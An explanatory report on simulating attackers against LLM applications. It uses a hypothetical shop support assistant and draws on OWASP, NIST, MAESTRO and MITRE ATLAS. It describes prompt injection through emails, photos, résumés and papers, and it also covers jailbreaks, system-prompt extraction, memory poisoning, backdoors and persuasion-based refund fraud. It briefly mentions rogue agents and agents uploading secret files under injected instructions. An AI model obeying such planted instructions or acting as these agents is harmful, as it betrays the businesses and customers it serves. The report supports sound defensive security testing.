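# Simulating real-world threat actors against LLM-based applications: frameworks, benchmarks and psychological manipulation tests

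## Who attacks LLM applications, and what a simulated attacker consists of

Simulating threat actors is a kind of security testing in which people or programs act as attackers against a piece of software, with the owner's permission, to show the owner how it would fare against a real attack. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat actor as "an individual or a group posing a threat", which covers a dishonest customer as well as an intelligence service. An LLM application is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to handle its input, such as a customer-service chatbot, an email assistant or a coding tool. An LLM generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or token.

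### The parts of an LLM application

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to LLM-based systems, notes that such a system includes user interfaces, databases, programming interfaces and modules that process input and output, as well as the model. An attacker can target any of these parts, and many of the weaknesses are the same as those in ordinary web software. The newer weaknesses are in the model and in the input it receives from the rest of the software.

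Imagine an online shop with a support assistant. It chats with customers on the shop's website, reads the emails they send, looks up orders and can issue small refunds without asking anyone. It has these parts:

- Instructions. The developer writes a text, the system prompt, that stands in front of everything else the model receives. The shop's version sets the tone, the returns policy and the cases that go to a human.
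- User input, which is whatever the customer types into the chat.
- Retrieved material: emails, order records and help pages that the software fetches and places before the model.
- Tools, meaning functions that the software runs when the model's output requests them. Here they look up an order or pay a refund.
- Permissions. The surrounding software limits whose orders the assistant may open and how much it may pay out.

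Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The software combines the system prompt, the message and a list of tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request for the order record. The software fetches the record, adds it to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request for a £9 refund. The software checks the amount against the ceiling, pays the refund and calls the model one last time to produce the reply.

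*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) formalises this cycle of model calls and processing steps. An application that chooses and carries out actions in this way is an agent, and the model inside it is the backbone model. The paper treats every call as stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing between calls and the software supplies the full text, called the context, each time. An attacker who has not tampered with the model itself can therefore influence it only through the context.

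### Instructions and data in one stream

The model's context is a single sequence of tokens, with markers that label which text came from the developer, the customer or a tool. The model should treat a tool's output as information, not as instructions, but in practice models don't reliably follow the labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) attributes this weakness to models inferring who is speaking more from how the text sounds than from its label.

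Many databases take commands in a language named SQL, and attackers learned to type commands into web forms so that the database executed them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never executes the data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, compare this flaw to one in LLM applications, which also send data and instructions through one channel. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees that the flaw exists but considers the comparison dangerous, because developers who think of SQL may wait for a complete fix instead of limiting the damage. Such a fix may never come, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in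 separation between instructions and data to enforce.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found a way to measure the problem. They give a model a task and a text to process, and slip in a small unrelated request, the probe. In one item the task is to judge the sentiment of a business report and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" turns up in the output, the model has answered the probe, because the word would hardly appear in a verdict on sentiment. Each item runs twice, once with the probe among the instructions, where the model ought to answer it, and once with the probe in the data, where it ought not to. The score is a fraction:

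separation = (items where the word appears only when the probe is in the instructions) ÷ (all items where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions)

A model that always kept the two apart would score 1, and one that treated them the same would score about 0. On 9,160 such items, none of the tested models separated the two well. Careful prompt wording and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts to build the separation into the model's architecture and uses the same score as its main measure. The models in the 2024 experiment are now old, but Ye and colleagues got GPT-5 family models to comply with harmful requests by exploiting the models' confusion about who is speaking.

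This failure can happen without an attacker. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a model in a simulated email client was told only to summarise incoming mail. One message, a friendly note about a team event, asked for a confirmation, and the model sent one. The shop assistant also reads email and has a refund tool, so the same failure could lead it to issue a refund.

According to David C, an attacker could do as much damage this way as they could with direct access to the model's tools. David C also relays a rule from other developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop would disable the refund tool whenever a stranger's email is in the context. This would also block the many honest refund requests that arrive by email.

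### Injection, jailbreak and misuse

Prompt injection attacks exploit this flaw. In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the application and types hostile instructions into it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material the application reads, such as an email or a web page. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a third party carries out indirect injection, often against the application's legitimate user.

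A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Moia and colleagues note that the literature often uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Confusing the two could cost the shop money, because a model that refuses every request for weapon-making instructions may still pay an undeserved refund. Someone who talks the assistant into paying one has not jailbroken it, since paying refunds is part of its job.

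Attacking an LLM application is also sometimes confused with using a model to attack somebody else, for instance by having it write fraudulent emails. Someone who wants fraudulent emails has little interest in the shop's orders or refund tool, and the victims have no connection to the shop. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list misuse as a separate goal. Bazinska and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define security as an adversary's ability to exploit an agent in the context of its deployment, and leave toxicity and reliability to a broader notion of safety. The distinction is less clear when somebody uses the shop assistant as a free chatbot to write those emails, since the shop then pays for the computing and may have to explain the output. Still, a test that consists of harmful requests to a bare model mostly provides evidence about misuse, because it contains no orders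 to look up and no money to steal.

### The attacker profile

A description of a simulated attacker needs to specify the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, resources and constraints. The classification by Vassilev and colleagues covers the first three. Resources and constraints matter when inferring from a test what a real person would manage to do.

The goals in that taxonomy are to disrupt the service for others, to make the system misperform in the attacker's favour, to obtain restricted information, and to enable misuse. Bazinska and colleagues list more specific goals for agents: data exfiltration, content injection, manipulation of decisions and behaviour, denial of service, compromise of systems and tools, and bypass of content policy. A simulation represents these goals realistically if it defines success as the attacker would, so a fraudster who gets a long apology but no money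 has failed. Bazinska and colleagues formally define an exploit much more broadly, as any attack that changes the model's output, so they score attacks by how close the output comes to the result the attacker wanted.

An attacker's access is the set of ways they can interact with or change the system. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the abilities to send queries, alter resources that the model will read, alter training data, and alter the model itself. Query access varies, because some interfaces let the user adjust how the model samples words or see the probabilities behind them. A shop's customer can do neither. A realistic test goes through the chat window or the inbox, with the shop's filters and refund limit in place. Sending the same text directly to the backbone model tests the model without those safeguards.

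An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete knowledge, including the model's internal parameters, in a white-box attack to minimal knowledge in a black-box attack, with grey-box attacks in between. Most outsiders start near the black-box end, but they can read the shop's published returns policy and they learn from every reply. The shop's own engineers know too much to play an outsider convincingly unless they set some of that knowledge aside.

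An attacker's resources are time, money, skill, accounts and computing power. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations of models may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to actors with "more time, resourcing, or luck". A team that tests for one afternoon will miss what an organised group finds in a month. Evaluations can also overestimate the vulnerabilities open to an attacker, as when a laboratory makes thousands of automated attempts to imitate someone trying to gain £20.

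Constraints are the things an attacker has to avoid, and the main one is usually being noticed. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal the early stages to anyone logging them. A real attacker risks being noticed with every failure, while a simulated attacker on a private copy of the application does not. To reproduce that risk, a test would also have to run the shop's monitoring and end the attack when the shop would have blocked the account.

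Testers may have good reason to make some fields unrealistic. An assistant that withstands attackers who have read its system prompt will probably withstand the same attackers if they haven't, so assuming they have read it gives the shop a safety margin. However, the resulting success rate does not estimate how often actual customers would succeed.

Three attackers on the shop assistant show how far the fields can differ.

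| | Refund fraudster | Outsider who plants text in an email | Rival shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Refunds for goods that arrived intact | Another customer's order details, or some action the shop never intended | The system prompt, with the shop's refund rules in it |
| Access | Chat window and a customer account | The support inbox only | Chat window |
| Knowledge | Published policy, own orders, lessons from earlier chats | A guess that software reads the mail and has tools | General experience with similar assistants |
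| Resources | Spare evenings, a few accounts, little technical skill | Some technical skill; emails cost almost nothing | Staff and a budget |
| Constraints | The shop can close the account, and small refunds justify only small effort | The email must get past spam filters and any staff who read it | Nobody must trace the attempt to the rival |

The refund ceiling is a good defence against the fraudster but not against the rival. The fraudster may need no technical trick and may instead rely on false authority or a hard-luck story, forms of pressure that persuasion research studies in people. The outsider often cannot see how the assistant reacted, so improving the attack is slower than in a chat. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset, so the rival may need less than the budget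 in the table. If the rival publishes the prompt, the fraudster's knowledge field quickly goes out of date.

### Frameworks, emulation plans and benchmarks

Red teaming is authorised testing in which the testers act as attackers. Vassilev and colleagues define it more loosely, as a structured effort to find flaws, often by adversarial methods, so a report that mentions "red teaming" may not describe a particular attacker. Adversary emulation is stricter, because the testers reproduce the documented behaviour of a known threat actor.

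An emulation plan lays that behaviour out in order. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) holds full plans, which follow one group, such as the payment-card thieves FIN6, from first entry to data theft, and micro plans, which cover behaviours that several groups share. Even these plans contain some invention. The prototype *Adversary Emulation Plans* from MITRE, a US research organisation, draw on public threat reports, but few of these describe how attackers chain techniques together, so the team filled the gaps from general red-teaming experience and left testers some latitude. An emulation plan for the shop would need a record of what an actual refund fraudster did.

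A framework is a structured account of what to consider, such as the NIST taxonomy or the risk lists of OWASP, a software-security community. It would help the shop identify the inbox as a route for injection, but it doesn't lay out a sequence of actions or measure anything.

A benchmark produces a score from defined tasks and a rule for success. According to Bazinska and colleagues, each test case requires a description of the agent and the exact moment of attack, a function that inserts the attack into the context, and a function that scores the output. This specification covers the attacker's goal and access but not their knowledge, resources or constraints, so anyone who wants to use the score to make predictions about real attackers has to supply those.

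The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks counted. It means little without the rule that defines success. For example, Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent asked to summarise a web page, and counted a success only when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Under that rule, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model, and 26% of the time against that one. An agent that repeated the hostile instruction in its summary without uploading anything would have counted as safe.

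The success rate per attempt also differs from an attacker's overall chance of success. If every attempt on the shop assistant had an independent 1% chance of producing a refund, a fraudster with a hundred attempts would get at least one refund with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the shop closed the account after five failures, the chance would be about 5%.

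## Expert frameworks: OWASP's guidance and the attacker it assumes

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. It has published a similar list for LLM applications since 2023, and the third edition came out in August 2026. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents. A shop that has its assistant tested may well get findings under OWASP's labels.

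### How OWASP ranks the risks

The first two editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list first appeared. In a 2024 article that Malware News republished, he reported more than 100 responses to a survey about what the second edition should contain.

For the 2026 edition, the project compared the practitioners' vote with 7,714 recorded incidents, collected from public databases of software security flaws and a database of harms involving AI. It used text classifiers to categorize the 6,639 incidents with enough detail and left the other 1,075, about 14%, out of the ranking. The vote counts for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leads chose this split because one noisy year of data could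 otherwise override the collective judgment of practitioners.

Incident data can still change an entry's position with a quarter of the weight. If OWASP took a weighted average of the two ranks, a risk that came 10th in the vote and 2nd by incidents would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, two places better than in the vote alone. A risk that came 1st in the vote and 11th by incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and would lose first place to any risk that came 2nd in both.

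Prompt injection kept first place, although it came first only in the vote and fell outside the top ten by incidents. A weighted average of scores, rather than ranks, could produce this result if prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin. The project leads' opinion about why the incident count is low may also have helped. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determines every final rank, whereas Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the document, calls that opinion the main reason prompt injection stayed first.

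OWASP names most of its risks after weaknesses in the software. The last column below describes them from the attacker's side.

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Influence over what the application does |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Harmful actions through the application's tools |
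| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | A way in through a supplier |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Lasting influence over the model or its data |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | A large bill for the owner, an outage, or a copy of the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Often nothing, as no attacker need be involved |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Knowledge that helps with other attacks |
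| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Private documents |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Access to browsers and servers that use the output |

OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so a label's meaning can change between editions. "LLM06" was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is now Unbounded Consumption, so a test report that cites LLM06 without a year is ambiguous.

### What an attacker gains from each risk

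An attacker who wants to influence the shop assistant while it is running would use prompt injection. Respan's summary of the 2026 entry says this covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input doesn't have to come from a user, or be readable or even visible to a person. For example, a photo of a broken mug could contain instructions. If the assistant kept notes about earlier chats, the notes could contain instructions too, and the attack would continue in every later session that loaded them.

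Other attackers act earlier, by corrupting the data that developers train a model on or the data that the application later retrieves. This is called data and model poisoning, and it is hard to detect because the system usually keeps working. A backdoor, for example, can leave the model's behaviour unchanged until a particular trigger appears, so the model passes routine tests. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the shop obtains from others, such as a popular adapter (a small downloadable file that adjusts a model to a task), and never has to contact the shop. Respan points out that a model's published documentation describes its origin but doesn't guarantee it, so developers need signatures and file hashes to check whether anyone has altered a file.

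Sensitive information disclosure covers data an attacker can get from logs, the arguments the model passes to tools, and properties such as response times, as well as from the assistant's replies. For example, the assistant might leave a customer's address out of its answer but still write it to a log that an outside contractor reads.

Hidden context exposure occurs when someone obtains text that customers are not supposed to see, as the rival shop tried to do. The 2025 edition covered only the system prompt. The new entry adds tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the software gives the model without showing the user. According to Invicti, the entry treats exposure mainly as a way to strengthen other attacks, and its severity scale runs from informational to critical. A fraudster who learns the refund limit knows how much to ask for, while one who obtains a password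 could get into the order database. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this text.

Many applications use embeddings to find relevant documents. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get similar numbers. Vector and embedding weaknesses arise in this search. An attacker may be able to reconstruct a text from its embedding. If several companies share one store of embeddings, an attacker may retrieve another company's documents. Neither attack needs a hostile instruction, so a prompt injection filter will not stop them.

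Excessive agency determines how much damage an attacker can do with the tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) lists OWASP's three causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The shop assistant would have all three if its mail-reading tool could also send mail, its database account could change orders as well as read them, and nobody had to confirm a large refund. Improper output handling also lets an attacker do damage through the assistant, but by way of ordinary software flaws. If the shop's staff page runs any code in the assistant's output, an attacker who influences that output can run a script in an employee's browser.

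Unbounded consumption lets an attacker cause harm without stealing anything, by sending requests that take little effort to make but a lot of computing to answer. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated model calls, searches and retries. Limiting the number of chat messages therefore does little to protect the shop's budget. The entry also covers an attacker who sends enough queries to build a copy of the model.

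Misinformation fits badly in a list of attacks because it can cause harm without an attacker. The term refers to false or unsupported output that looks credible enough for a person or program to act on. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

A single attack can involve several entries. A stranger's email could inject instructions, excessive permissions could let the assistant open every customer's orders, and its reply could disclose them. An analyst could reasonably file that incident under any of the three entries, which makes the incident counts harder to interpret.

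### Why prompt injection is scarce in the incident record

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. Invicti's article goes further and treats the low count as proof that the defences are working. The count can't prove this, because a company that blocked a thousand hostile emails and a company that never received one both contribute zero incidents. To tell them apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempted and against which defences, but the databases record only incidents.

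Some evidence favours the defence effect. The standard injections that Ye and colleagues tried rarely worked on most models, so recent models do resist familiar attacks. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and claimed that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better detection by the models is probably not why injections are missing from the record. The effective defences may lie outside the model, as the refund ceiling does, in which case injections still succeed but do too little damage for anyone to report.

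The history of SQL injection also fits poorly with OWASP's explanation. Web developers have had a reliable fix for more than twenty years and have worked hard to apply it, yet SQL injection flaws still reach vulnerability databases in large numbers.

Under-reporting would explain the difference better. Vulnerability databases suit flaws in widely installed products, because customers need to know which version to replace. A shop that discovers an email with injected instructions in its own assistant can change the configuration the same day and has no patch to announce, so its customers may never hear of the attack. If the attack succeeded without visible signs, the shop may not know about it either.

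Some attempted attacks are unlikely to appear in any vulnerability database. Search Engine Journal reports that about 1% of résumés carry hidden instructions, but an applicant who gets past a screening tool this way produces no incident report. It also describes an experiment in which researchers planted instructions in 100 real papers, ran them through ChatGPT and Gemini, and collected 42,000 outputs. Instructions to judge the paper favourably, refuse the task or redirect the reader elsewhere worked more than 98% of the time on both systems. Neither finding shows how many real attacks succeed, because the résumé figure covers only attempts and the experiment tested models with no defences built around them.

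The way incidents were sorted could also lower the injection count, even if injection was a common cause. OWASP's definition of excessive agency applies regardless of what caused the model to misbehave. If the classifiers assigned each incident to one risk, and a report described deleted files in detail but mentioned the injection only in passing, they would probably have labeled the incident excessive agency. Auditing a few hundred records and marking every contributing risk would show how often this happened.

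Practitioners may also fear prompt injection too much. It is the oldest and best-known weakness specific to LLMs, and a speaker can demonstrate it on stage in a minute. Some prominent supporters of the list also have a commercial interest in the subject. OWASP's (2026) announcement of the edition quotes Wilson, an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for agents. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. If the fear were excessive, applications with weak defences should suffer few successful injections even when attackers try. The résumé and paper examples suggest otherwise, at least for attacks that need only change a verdict.

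Under-reporting and sorting seem likely to explain part of the gap, and the defence effect may explain some of the rest, but nobody can yet say how much. The low incident count is therefore no reason for testers to leave injection out. They also can't use it to set how often simulated attackers should try injection or succeed at it.

Incident counts can also mix research demonstrations with real attacks. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a public dataset of similar size, holds 7,725 entries, which its announcement describes as a mixture of real-world and research incidents. A researcher who breaks into a chatbot to write a paper has different motives from a thief and usually stops after proving the point. Counts that combine the two partly measure what researchers like to publish. The shop would have to separate the demonstrations from the crimes before using such a dataset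 to learn about threat actors.

### Why misinformation is common in the record

Misinformation has the widest gap on the list, in the opposite direction. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranks near the top by incident count. OWASP thinks practitioners underestimate it because they still picture a user reading a wrong answer in a chat window. In newer applications, the wrong answer may trigger a tool call or feed into another program, leading to a wrong action.

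That is plausible, but the choice of sources would produce a gap by itself, and the vote and the incident data could both be accurate. One of the databases collects harms involving AI, and false output is an obvious way for an AI system to harm someone. A security practitioner asked to rank security risks may think mostly about attackers. Advait Patel, a security engineer, similarly told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm.

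Incident records probably also overrepresent the failures that people notice. A customer who receives a false answer from a chatbot can take a screenshot and complain in public, while the victim of an indirect injection usually sees a normal reply.

A high rank for misinformation has limited importance for simulating attackers. It gives the shop a good reason to ask the assistant several hundred ordinary questions about returns and check the answers, but that test doesn't involve an attacker. Misinformation involves one when somebody tries to profit from a false answer. The refund fraudster might question the assistant until it states a more generous returns policy than the real one, then demand that the shop honour it. The tester would measure how often the assistant gives such an answer under pressure and whether the shop's staff would pay.

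### An attacker who has already fooled the model

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition. According to Bargury, expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. That agreement fits the advice given throughout the document, which Invicti quotes: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead build the surrounding software so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity-software company, told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still left some hope that a model could resist being fooled, but the new one does not.

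So OWASP assumes an attacker who eventually gets past the model. This suggests a test that takes little effort, because nobody has to write an attack. The shop's engineers take a private copy of the assistant, replace the model with a script that requests whatever a thief would want, and see which requests the rest of the software allows. If the script can obtain a £500 refund or another customer's address, the shop has a problem no matter how well its model resists persuasion.

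Such a test shows how much damage an attack could do at most, but not how likely that damage is. The shop might find that a fooled assistant can lose £50 per conversation. The yearly loss could be £50 or £50,000, depending on how many people try and how often they succeed, and OWASP's list has no figures for either.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, rejects the emphasis on restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that agents produce new behaviour every time they run, so nobody can inspect and approve it in advance, and that an agent with fewer powers is also less able to find and repair its own faults. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and preventing a repeat. His first argument is strong against lists of approved behaviour but weaker against a refund ceiling, which works without predicting what the assistant will do. Quick detection would limit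 a fraudster who needs many small refunds, but it comes too late for a customer whose address has already leaked.

### The agentic list and the red teaming guide

OWASP has a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Invicti explains that the LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems. The agentic risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents, which drift into harmful behaviour on their own. Others concern groups of agents, in which a forged message or a single mistake can spread from one agent to the next.

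Respan notes that many real incidents could be classified under either list. Suppose an email makes the shop assistant abandon its support work and start collecting customers' addresses. A tester could label this prompt injection under the LLM list or goal hijacking under the agentic one.

The agentic list is more useful for identifying kinds of attacker. For example, someone who poisons an agent's memory might write to the shop on Monday and profit on Friday from a conversation with a different customer. A test that runs each conversation in isolation can't represent that attacker. But a rogue agent may need no outside attacker, so an attacker profile is unsuitable for studying it.

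Neither list explains how to run a test. OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide, published in January 2025, does. Respan names its phases as model evaluation, implementation, system and runtime, and each gives the tester a different view of the shop assistant:

- In model evaluation, the testers examine the backbone model by itself, for example for its tendency to follow instructions found in data.
- The implementation phase adds what the developer built around the model. Here the testers would try to get past the system prompt, the filters and the retrieval of help pages.
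- For the system phase they take the whole deployment, with the order database, the payment service and the software that came from suppliers.
- At runtime they look at the assistant in use, where customers, staff and other programs respond to what it does.

The refund fraudster only ever meets the assistant at runtime, so results from the earlier phases mainly help the shop locate a weakness.

In the guide, threat modelling comes before choosing attacks. A threat model describes what the shop wants to protect, who might attack it and by which routes, so an attacker profile belongs in this step. A team that skips it can test for all ten LLM risks without imitating anyone who has a reason to attack the shop.

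A tester's access also limits what a test can cover. Respan recommends matching each of the ten risks to a feature of the application, then separating the risks that a tester can reach through conversation from those that require access to the development process. A tester with only the chat window can try prompt injection and hidden context exposure but cannot establish whether the model's supplier shipped a backdoor, so they should report supply-chain risk as untested rather than passed. Respan sells tests of this kind, but its advice is more credible because following it would make Respan's own results look less complete.

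### How NIST and MAESTRO describe an attacker

OWASP starts from weaknesses, while the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, starts from the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method for agents, starts from the system's architecture. Ken Huang published it in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, the data, the software that runs the agent, the infrastructure and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers.

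In OWASP's terms, the rival shop's attempt to get the system prompt is hidden context exposure. In NIST's terms, the shop is an attacker who seeks restricted information, can send queries and knows little about the system. An analyst using MAESTRO would trace where the refund rules are stored and which layers they pass through on the way to the chat window, and might notice that the rules also sit in an unprotected monitoring log.

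These approaches work well together. MAESTRO helps find the attack routes, OWASP's entries describe what tends to go wrong along them, and NIST's terms describe who might use them. None of them specifies the rival's budget or its fear of being traced, which determine how many attempts it would make.

### An attacker profile from one OWASP entry

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of the list, so its entry is a fair test of how fully OWASP profiles an attacker. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* lists what an injection can achieve, including access to the functions available to the model, commands in connected systems and influence over critical decisions. It also warns of instructions hidden in images that accompany harmless text. The shop receives this kind of input when customers send photos of damaged goods.

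| Field | What OWASP supplies | What the tester invents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Use of the application's functions, or a changed decision | A £40 refund for a lamp that arrived intact |
| Access | Any material the model reads, images included | A photo attached to a damage claim |
| Knowledge | Very little | The published returns policy and a guess that software reads the photos |
| Resources | Very little | Two customer accounts, a free image editor and a few evenings |
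| Constraints | Very little | Staff check photos for claims above £50, and the shop closes an account after three rejected claims |

OWASP's guidance fills in most of the access field. It also lists possible goals, but the tester has to choose one and define what counts as success. For the fraudster, success means that the money leaves the shop's account.

The invented fields greatly affect the result. One tester might submit five altered photos over a month and stop when the shop closes the accounts. Another might use a program to submit thousands to a private copy of the assistant. Both could report a finding under LLM01, perhaps with very different success rates, and a manager who sees only the label could not tell which attacker the result describes.

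The tester can fill in these fields using what the shop already knows. Its refund records show how much dishonest customers usually claim and how many accounts they open, and its support staff know which stories they hear most often. But that information concerns people who deceived human staff. Fraudsters who know they are dealing with software may behave differently, for example by trying more often, because a rejection from a program causes no embarrassment.

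### Where social influence fits

The fraudster might also skip the hidden instructions and tell the assistant that the lamp was a present for a dying relative, or claim to be a manager from head office. None of OWASP's ten LLM risks is specifically about this kind of persuasion. Its definition of prompt injection is broad enough to include it, since a sad story is an input that could change the refund decision in a way the developer did not intend. But much of the advice for that risk concerns content that shouldn't be giving instructions, whereas a customer is entitled to tell the assistant why they want a refund.

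The agentic list includes human-agent trust exploitation, but that risk concerns people who trust an agent too much, so the software influences the person. NIST's taxonomy lists role-play among the techniques for attacking a model directly, as one of several ways to set its instructions against each other. That overlaps with the false manager but not with the dying relative. MAESTRO lists the manipulation of an agent's goals as a threat but doesn't separate persuasion from other means. A persuasion test would fit in the runtime phase of the Red Teaming Guide, which examines how people deal with the finished system, but the tester would have to design the test.

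None of these documents treats social influence on the model as a separate class, so the shop's test report can list both a hidden instruction in a photo and a story about a dying relative as LLM01, even though they need different fixes. The shop could deal with the photo by keeping text found in images away from the refund tool, but to deal with the story it needs a rule about what evidence justifies a refund.

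## Records of real attacks: incident reports, MITRE ATLAS and adversary emulation

Testers who use OWASP's lists still have to invent most details about the attacker. They can take some of those details from records of past attacks, which describe what particular people did to particular systems. MITRE collects such records in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public knowledge base.

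### How ATLAS records an attack

ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into the system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 data in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contain 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. They are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a similar model to practise on.

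Each ATLAS case study breaks one attack into steps and lists the technique used in each step, the tactic it served, a short description and the next step. In one case, fraudsters attacked the face recognition system of a foreign tax authority. They bought identity details and photos on the black market, opened accounts in the victims' names, got past the face check with animated photos and sent invoices to supposed clients. MITRE (2023) puts the losses at more than $77 million.

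The sequence is useful to a red team because it includes the parts of the attack that had little to do with AI. The fraud also depended on opening an account with a stolen identity, and testers who examined only the face check would not learn how easy that was.

New cases can also lead MITRE to add techniques to ATLAS. When it expanded ATLAS to cover generative AI, it drew on incidents from 2023, including a weakness that let a malicious website inject instructions into ChatGPT through a plugin.

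ATLAS includes both real attacks and demonstrations by researchers. Eight of its first eleven case studies describe work by researchers or security teams. The tax fraud is one of the other three. In another, somebody uploaded altered ransomware samples to a shared platform, which caused security vendors to begin misclassifying files. The third concerns Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. A group of users sent it racist messages until it repeated the language to others.

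Only the people who attacked Tay resemble hostile customers of the shop assistant. They used the ordinary chat interface and needed numbers and persistence but no technical skill. However, Tay learned from what users typed and the shop assistant doesn't, so the shop could use the attackers' profile but not their method.

### What the maturity labels separate

In September 2025 MITRE began to label each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

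- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

Visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by these labels. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the filter as a way to prioritize between emerging and mature threats.

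A technique needs only one incident to be labeled Realized, so the label doesn't mean that the technique is common. The labels also don't measure how much damage a technique can do. If the shop tested only for techniques labeled Realized in the July 2026 data, it would keep jailbreaking and the crafting of hostile prompts. It would drop system prompt extraction, which is only Feasible, and so would stop simulating the rival shop. It would also drop the use of an agent's tools, which is Demonstrated, even though the refund tool is the part of the assistant that can lose money.

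Some labels are also hard to reconcile. In a February 2026 report on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on its user's computer, MITRE (2026) labelled data theft through an agent's tools as Realized. In July, the general technique of using an agent's tools was still labelled only Demonstrated, even though stealing data through a tool requires using the tool.

ATLAS labels phishing with deepfakes (fake audio or video of a real person) Feasible, but the entry cites many actual frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The victims were people rather than AI systems, which may be why MITRE did not label the technique Realized. Someone who used the filter without reading the entry could easily conclude that no criminal had tried it.

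The shop would do better to use the labels to decide which entries to read first. Excluding a technique for lack of a public incident would repeat the mistake of leaving out prompt injection because OWASP's incident count is low.

### The 2026 expansion

Much of the recent growth of ATLAS comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced that the phase that had just ended had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. MITRE also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and set up a faster procedure for investigating major incidents, which it first used for OpenClaw.

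MITRE ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025. By July 2026 their numbering, which starts at zero, had reached 67, so there could be up to 68. Many of the additions concern AI agents. The September 2025 update added techniques for planting false content in an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing credentials stored in that configuration.
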